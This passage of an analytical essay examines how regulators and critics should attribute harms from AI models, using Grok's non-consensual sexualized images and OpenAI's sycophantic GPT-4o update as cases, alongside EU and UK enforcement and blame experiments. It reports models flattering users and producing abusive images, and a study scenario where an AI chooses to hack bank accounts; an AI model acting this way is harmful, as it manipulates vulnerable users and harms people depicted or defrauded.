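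The intent of X and xAI is less clear. Vergnolle argues that the safeguards "were removed, or never built" for the sake of speed, edginess and market value, and cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. xAI had marketed a "spicy" mode for generating images and video. That marketing shows that xAI wanted sexual content, but not that it wanted images of children or of people who hadn't consented. The size of the safety team is better evidence of recklessness or negligence than of intent. After the first reports, though, X knew what Grok was doing, and it accepted the result for as long as it left the function running.

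The British regulator, Ofcom, didn't need to settle any of this before acting. On January 12, it began investigating whether X had assessed the risks before changing its service, taken appropriate steps to keep illegal content from users, removed it quickly, and checked ages properly (Ofcom, 2026). These duties apply whether or not X wanted the images. The law firm Simmons & Simmons pointed out in *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act* (2026) that the investigation covered sharing the images but not creating them, because the offense of creating them was not yet in force. In response, the government announced that it would bring that offense into force and also criminalize supplying "nudification" tools, so both users and developers could be guilty of an offense.

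The European Commission ordered X on January 8 to keep its internal documents about Grok until the end of 2026. It later opened an investigation under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok. In one, X classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item".

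Neither investigation had produced a final decision by early December 2026. In October, Ofcom disclosed new restrictions on Grok and began deciding whether X had met its duties, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). Ofcom dropped age checks from the rest of the investigation after X changed its systems. Reuters found, according to the same article, that Grok was still making sexualized images even when users said that the people shown had not consented. The Commission's €120 million fine against X in late 2025 concerned the platform's blue checkmarks (Cook and Chan, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*, 2026).

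### A ban that covers several causes

European legislators meanwhile wrote a new rule. Since December 2, 2026, Article 5 has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which added the ban, a company that puts a system on the market can break it in either of two ways:

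- It intends the system to produce such images.
- The system's design, training or functions make the images a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", and the company has not built in reasonable and adequate safeguards.

A deployer, meaning a professional user, breaks the ban only by using the system for the purpose of making such images. Criminal law has to deal with private users. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, with the higher figure applying to large companies.

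A regulator can apply this ban without deciding whether intent, training or users were the main cause. This works fairly well for images, because an inspector can enter a prompt and look at the result. A similar ban on sycophancy would be harder, since legislators would first have to define how much agreement is too much.

The developer's intent is obvious when a site is built to undress people, but enforcing the ban also requires finding someone to fine. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported that nine of the ten most popular nudification sites remained available in the EU after the ban took effect. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, had warned in October that most of the harm came from small, often offshore sites. They recommended extending duties to app stores, payment companies and web hosts.

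### Matching the remedy to the cause

When a regulator does know the cause, it can choose a more precise remedy. Each remedy has a different cost if the attribution is wrong:

| Attribution | Suitable remedy | Cost if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Developer intent | Fines, loss of contracts, disclosure of the instruction or policy | An innocent company is punished, and the model may keep the tendency |
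| Training artifact | Testing before release, a deadline for correction, incident reports | A deliberate policy passes as a bug, and the company keeps its reason to repeat it |
| User mix | Safer default settings, age limits, crisis safeguards | Everyone else still gets a harmful model, and excluded users may lose real help |
| User feedback | Limits on using ratings and return rates in training and launch decisions | The company loses useful information about what helps people |

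Suppose an agency decides that a vendor deliberately made its model partisan, when the slant came from pre-training text. The agency cancels the contract and buys another model, which has much the same slant because it was trained on similar text.

The opposite mistake is just as serious. If executives repeatedly choose whichever model brings the most users back, ordering them to add a sycophancy test leaves that incentive in place. The next model may pass the test and keep people talking in some other way. A disclosure order covering launch decisions would be more useful because it would reveal how much weight executives gave the return rate when choosing a model.

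Age limits are easy to explain, but they prevent few harmful replies when most users are adults and the model fails as often with adults as with minors. Suppose a model has 1,000 conversations with people in crisis, 100 of them with minors, and gives harmful replies in 2% of cases regardless of age. Excluding the minors would reduce the number of harmful replies from 20 to 18, while lowering the failure rate to 0.5% would reduce it to 5. Age limits make more sense when a model is much more dangerous for children than for adults, or when the content is unsuitable for children even if the model works as intended.

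### What investigators would need to see

Regulators can choose among these remedies only if they have the relevant records:

| Record | What it could help to establish |
|---|---|
| Every version of the system prompt, with edit and access logs | Whether an instruction changed the behavior, and who wrote it |
| Checkpoints and training data | When the tendency appeared, and whether retraining without suspect data removes it |
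| Reward definitions, their weights, and rater guidelines | What the developer rewarded |
| A random sample of conversations, with personal details removed | How often the behavior occurs, and with which users |
| Test results and launch decisions | What staff knew, and when |

The EU's AI Office, part of the Commission, has the strongest powers on paper. Since July 2026, it has supervised most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, as well as AI built into very large platforms. Under the 2026 regulation, it can order a company to explain its systems, give access to them and keep relevant data. It can also inspect premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and bring in independent experts. These powers could cover nearly everything in the table.

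The EU's AI Office can investigate only to enforce the AI Act, and sycophancy alone doesn't breach the Act. None of the investigative powers listed in the Act expressly lets the Office make a company train a new version of a model, which may be the only way to test whether a particular training reward caused the sycophancy.

Incident reports supply much less. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as some used in hiring or education, to report serious incidents within 15 days, or 10 if someone has died. The 2026 regulation postponed the main high-risk rules until December 2027 at the earliest, and an ordinary chatbot usually isn't high-risk. The Act also requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents. Under the EU's voluntary code of practice, their reports should include an analysis of the root cause, including the user's inputs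 and any failed safeguards. This analysis would be valuable after a death, but a gradual rise in flattery would probably never lead to a report.

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most powerful models, sets an even higher threshold. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These incidents mainly involve catastrophic harm, stolen weights or loss of control over a model. A chatbot that encouraged one user's suicide would not normally qualify. The law also protects some employees who report serious dangers, but mainly catastrophic ones.

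Outside auditors could fill some of these gaps. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to hire them by December 31 under the voluntary White House accord of September 2026. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later. An auditor who checks only whether a company follows its own procedures could approve a launch like that of OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update, because those procedures didn't include a sycophancy test. To explain such a model's behavior, the auditor would need its reward definitions and checkpoints, and permission to report what they show.

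Legal access to internal documents is also worth little if the fine for refusing is small. In September 2026, Ofcom (2026) fined a pornography provider £700,000 for having no age checks but only £30,000 for ignoring a binding request for information. A large AI developer would readily pay that much to keep a damaging launch memo private.

### Acting before the cause is known

The best argument for acting early is that a regulator can often learn how to reduce a harm long before it learns the cause. Malaysia restricted access to Grok on January 11 and said the restriction would last until effective safeguards were in place. Almost eleven months later, Ofcom and the Commission still had not reached a final decision. OpenAI likewise withdrew its GPT-4o update before publishing a detailed explanation of the flattery.

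Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 40% chance that a chatbot's memory feature causes 50 serious injuries a month, and an investigation will take two months. Switching the feature off in the meantime would prevent 40 injuries on average (0.4 × 50 × 2). The regulator should compare that with what users would lose, including any injuries the feature prevents. It doesn't need to know whether the developer intended this effect.

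The first argument against the order is the 60% chance that memory is harmless. In that case the order prevents no injuries, and the company may stop looking for the real cause. Quick fixes can also hide a problem, as when OpenAI told its coding agent not to mention goblins without removing the habit from the model. Blocking a whole service affects people who use it lawfully. Ofcom calls court-ordered blocking "a significant regulatory intervention" because it limits access to services and information. Emergency powers are especially dangerous where the alleged harm is political slant, because a government could use them against answers it dislikes.

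Hasty legislation also has drawbacks. In comments collected by the Council of the EU on the 2026 regulation, Finland objected that new prohibitions would make the rules less predictable and delay the rest of the law. Ireland, whose minister had blamed users, supported a ban on systems that enable such images. Vergnolle questions whether Europe needed new provisions when it had not vigorously enforced its existing ones.

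These objections apply much less to temporary measures that a regulator can easily reverse than to permanent bans and large fines. If a model shows a dangerous tendency, it seems reasonable for the regulator to require a safeguard or a return to an earlier model immediately, set a date to review the order, and delay any penalty that depends on intent until investigators have seen the records. The company should also have to preserve those records from the first day, including checkpoints it would normally delete. The Commission's January preservation order to X lasts only until the end of 2026, so the evidence about Grok could lose that protection within weeks unless the Commission extends the order or decides the case first.

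## What each attribution changes in public criticism of AI companies

Journalists, campaigners and users can't order a company to hand over its records, so they often judge it before anyone knows why its model misbehaved. Experiments on how people assign blame help predict which explanations the public will accept.

### How people assign blame

In *Intentional Action and Side-Effects in Ordinary Language*, Knobe (2003) had participants read about a company chairman who is told that a new program will increase profits and also harm the environment. The chairman says he doesn't care about the environment and starts the program for the money, and the environment is harmed. Other participants read the same story with "help" in place of "harm". In the first group, 82% said the chairman harmed the environment intentionally, but in the second, only 23% said he helped it intentionally. The review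 *The Knobe Effect* reports the same pattern with other stories and in other cultures and age groups. One explanation is that people compare the chairman's attitude with the one he ought to have. He ought to be reluctant to harm the environment, so they treat his indifference as a choice to harm it.

Most people would therefore probably say that an executive intentionally made a chatbot flatter its users if the executive ignored a tester's warning about the flattery because only growth mattered to them. The executive accepted the flattery without aiming at it, so some public arguments about intent are about what "intent" means. After its April 2025 update, OpenAI wrote that good qualities such as supportiveness "can have unintended side effects". Participants in Knobe's study might reject the word "unintended" if managers had foreseen the effects and not cared. But the chairman in that study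 knew exactly what would happen, and it is unclear how much OpenAI's managers knew.

People seem to be more forgiving when an algorithm causes the harm. In *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage Than Human Discrimination*, Bigman and colleagues found that people were less outraged by discrimination when an algorithm was responsible, and less likely to find the company legally liable. Companies also got less credit when algorithms, rather than employees, reduced gender inequality. Bigman and colleagues had predicted the weaker outrage because people think machines "lack the motivation to be prejudiced". Knowing more about AI didn't remove the effect among Norwegian tech workers. But participants were angrier about a biased hiring algorithm when its programmers were men at a company known for sexism.

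Neither set of experiments involved chatbots, but together they suggest that the public will be much angrier at a manager who read a warning and launched a model anyway than at an algorithm that flattered someone, even if both descriptions fit the same events.

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) examines how much people blame an AI, its user and its developer. In the first story, a user asks an AI to make money and the AI decides to hack bank accounts. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants gave the AI an average blame score of 78 and the user 45. In another version, the user told the AI to hack the accounts, and the average scores were 47 for the AI and 87 for the user.

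When Carro and Lagnado added a developer to the story in a later experiment, participants held the user less responsible, especially if the user's request had been innocent, but their judgments of the AI hardly changed. They judged a developer that had skipped its security tests about as harshly as one that had run the tests and ignored the results. This doesn't show that people consider the two equally bad, because the developer that ignored its results always appeared alongside the criminal user, who may have drawn some of the blame away from it.

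If these results carry over to real events, a company that blames its users will be most convincing when the users asked for the harmful output, as they did with Grok's sexualized images, and less convincing once somebody describes what the company did. Blaming users should be unconvincing in cases of sycophancy, because people who get flattering answers have often asked an innocent question.

Blame that people assign to the AI itself can end up with the victim. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases where generative AI had contributed to an unintended harm. About 36% assigned some fault to the AI. The researchers then explained that an AI can't legally be at fault, and asked everyone to divide the fault again among the victim, the user and the company that had deployed the AI. The table shows one participant's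 answers about a leaked manuscript, with two ways of redistributing the AI's share:

| | Victim | Company | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Company takes the AI's whole share | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| All three shares grow in proportion | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Second answer | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

This participant assigned the company less fault than before. Among the 97 judgments that had blamed the AI, 71 (73%) moved some of its fault to the victim or the user instead of the company. That figure includes people who scaled up all three shares in proportion. In 26 of 95 judgments (27%), the victim or user received more fault than proportional scaling would have given them. Some of these changes may be ordinary inconsistency, since no comparison group answered twice with the AI still included. Even so, a critic who writes only that "the chatbot"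 misled someone may leave some readers blaming that person. Naming the company's decision makes this less likely.

### Is the purpose of a system what it does?

Some critics think a company's intentions hardly matter. They often quote the management consultant Stafford Beer's saying that "the purpose of a system is what it does". In *Systems*, Anil Dash (2024) defends a strong version, in which "the machine is never broken" and we should start by assuming that a system's results are what its designers wanted. Dash argues that people who judge institutions by their good intentions keep supporting harmful ones, and that those in charge will change a system only when pressured over its actual effects.

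In *Highlights From The Comments On POSIWID*, Scott Alexander objects that the saying "the purpose of a system is what it does" (POSIWID) fails to distinguish aims from failures. New York's buses emit carbon dioxide, for example, but the city runs them to transport people. Alexander also argues that an organization's real purpose should help us predict what it will do. A cancer hospital that cures 66% of its patients would welcome a cheap way to cure more, and if its cure rate were about to reach 70%, nobody there would try to bring it back down to 66%.

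Aashish Reddy's *Come On Scott Alexander* gives the saying a narrower form that is easier to defend. Reddy accepts that a hospital's failures happen mostly because cancer is hard to cure. But a civil service may be slow because it rewards caution, and it could become faster by rewarding something else. Reddy thinks it is reasonable to infer an organization's purpose from a result when its incentives produce that result and it could change them, whatever its leaders' personal goals.

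A persistent harm is weaker evidence of a company's intent when the harm is hard to prevent. Suppose a critic thinks there is a 10% chance that a company wants its models to flatter users. Suppose also that companies that want this release a flattering model 90% of the time, and companies that try to prevent it fail 30% of the time. One flattering release should raise the critic's estimate to 25%, and a second, independent one to 50%. But if companies that try to prevent flattery fail 80% of the time, two flattering releases should raise the estimate only to 12%. Sycophancy appears even in open models whose developers earn nothing from longer conversations, which suggests that it is fairly hard to avoid.

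The pursuit of growth explains OpenAI's conduct better than a desire for flattery for its own sake. A company with that desire probably wouldn't have replaced GPT-4o with the less validating GPT-5. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI hired an audience measurement company in early 2023 to track how often people used ChatGPT, which was controversial inside the company at the time. In October 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told employees that the safer model wasn't connecting with users. An attached memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. Even the withdrawal of the April 2025 update fits this explanation, because the update's flattery had annoyed OpenAI's most vocal users.

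One of Alexander's readers, Leah Libresco Sargeant, proposed asking whether a system would willingly switch to producing the good effect without the bad one. OpenAI would presumably welcome a model that didn't flatter people if they returned to it just as often. By this test, growth is one of OpenAI's purposes but flattery isn't. Alexander replied that people inside an organization might give different answers. That was true at OpenAI, where some employees objected to the April model before its launch.

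The strong version of the saying would hide that disagreement, but treating the flattery as mere bad luck would ignore the incentives that favored it. Critics can reasonably say that OpenAI's way of choosing models rewarded flattery, without claiming anyone there wanted it.

### What a fair criticism would claim

If the developer intended the harmful tendency, critics can fairly accuse the developer of bad intentions. They need evidence of what people at the company wanted, such as an instruction, a memo or an employee's testimony. Profit is only evidence of a motive, because a company can profit from behavior it never planned. If staff merely knew of the tendency and released the model anyway, critics should accuse the company of accepting the tendency and say what the company gained by doing so.

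For a training artifact, the fair charge is usually poor testing or ignored warnings. Critics need evidence that the company didn't run a suitable test that was available, or, if they claim managers ignored a warning, evidence of what it said and who read it before the launch. General complaints about a company's safety culture are weaker evidence. For example, Georgetown Law notes that OpenAI dissolved its superalignment team in 2024 and, according to the Financial Times, substantially cut the time and resources for safety testing by April 2025. The cut could well have affected that month's ChatGPT update. But the superalignment team mainly studied how to control far more capable future systems, so its closure does little to explain why nobody tested ChatGPT for flattery.

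When the harm depends on who uses the model, critics can accuse the company of *failing to protect foreseeable users*. They have to show that the company could have expected such users and had a reasonable safeguard available, but not that the model got worse. OpenAI had early notice of vulnerable users. In 2020, its staff debated the risks of Replika, a companion app that used its technology. Some Replika users later wrote that they needed their companions to manage depression and suicidal tendencies. Gretchen Krueger, then at OpenAI, asked the company's model about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. Yet when ChatGPT began attracting intensely attached users in early 2025, OpenAI's investigators were searching conversations for problems such as fraud and foreign influence operations, but not for signs of self-harm or distress.

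During the Replika debate, some employees argued that adults should be free to do what they wanted. Critics should therefore say which safeguard they want and what other users would lose because of it. Other users would lose very little from better replies to suicidal people, but a ban on companionship would take away something many adults value.

If user feedback contributed to the harm, it makes more sense to criticize the company for how much weight it gave to ratings or return visits than the users who pressed thumbs-up. Those users couldn't have known how their ratings would change the model.

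A charge can become more serious over time even if nobody learns anything new about the training, because the company learns about the harm. OpenAI's handling of GPT-4o shows how this happens:

| Decision | What was known by then | Fair charge |
|---|---|---|
| Launching the April 2025 update | Sycophancy was a recognized risk, and some testers thought the model felt off | Poor testing, or ignored warnings if the people who approved the launch had read them |
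| Restoring the March version days later | Altman said that recent updates were too sycophantic | Accepting a flattering model to keep its other improvements |
| Keeping GPT-4o available in October 2025 | Altman said that it was harming some users | Accepting a known harm |

OpenAI can still defend the last decision, since paying customers had asked for the old model, but not as an accident.

Repeated failures are good evidence that a company accepts a fault only if the same fault recurs and the company has had the time and means to fix it. xAI's explanations for Grok's failures in February, May and July 2025 may all be true, but by July the company had good reason to know that its controls over Grok's instructions were weak.

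A company that discovers a harm may also have to tell the people affected. Georgetown Law asks how OpenAI, after withdrawing the April update, told users that they had received answers the company considered a safety concern. Critics could fairly object if it didn't tell them, even if the flattery was accidental.

### Who gains from each explanation

Companies have reason to call harmful behavior a bug because, if the experiments by Bigman and colleagues apply, that explanation reduces both outrage and the public's sense that the company is liable. Blaming users shifts responsibility to people who usually can't answer back. Critics have an incentive to allege intent, since deliberate manipulation makes a better headline than a missing test and can support punitive damages in court. Alexander complains that people often pick the effect they like least and declare it the system's purpose.

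Exaggeration can also help the company. If critics say that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to flatter people and the records later contradict them, OpenAI can claim to have been cleared. The better-supported criticism, that it launched a model its own staff found too flattering, may then get little attention.

Harsh criticism may also discourage companies from explaining their failures. OpenAI admitted in its longer post-mortem that it had no launch test for sycophancy. Critics, including Georgetown Law, have since used that admission against the company. Another company might reasonably publish a vaguer account.

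The reply is that a company remains responsible for a failure it explains honestly, because the explanation doesn't undo the harm. If honesty ended all criticism, a company could repeat the same failure and confess each time. But critics can condemn the failure without treating the confession as a further offense, and save their harshest criticism for companies that hide what they know.

The less likely a company is to get caught, the harsher that criticism would have to be to make candor the better choice. Suppose a company would lose 10 units of reputation by publishing a candid post-mortem, and would have a 30% chance of exposure if it stayed silent. If it would also lose 10 units when exposed, its average loss from silence is only 3, so it does better by saying nothing. Candor becomes the better choice only if the company would lose more than about 33 units when exposed. If whistleblowers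 and subpoenas raised the chance of exposure to 80%, that threshold would fall to 12.5 units.
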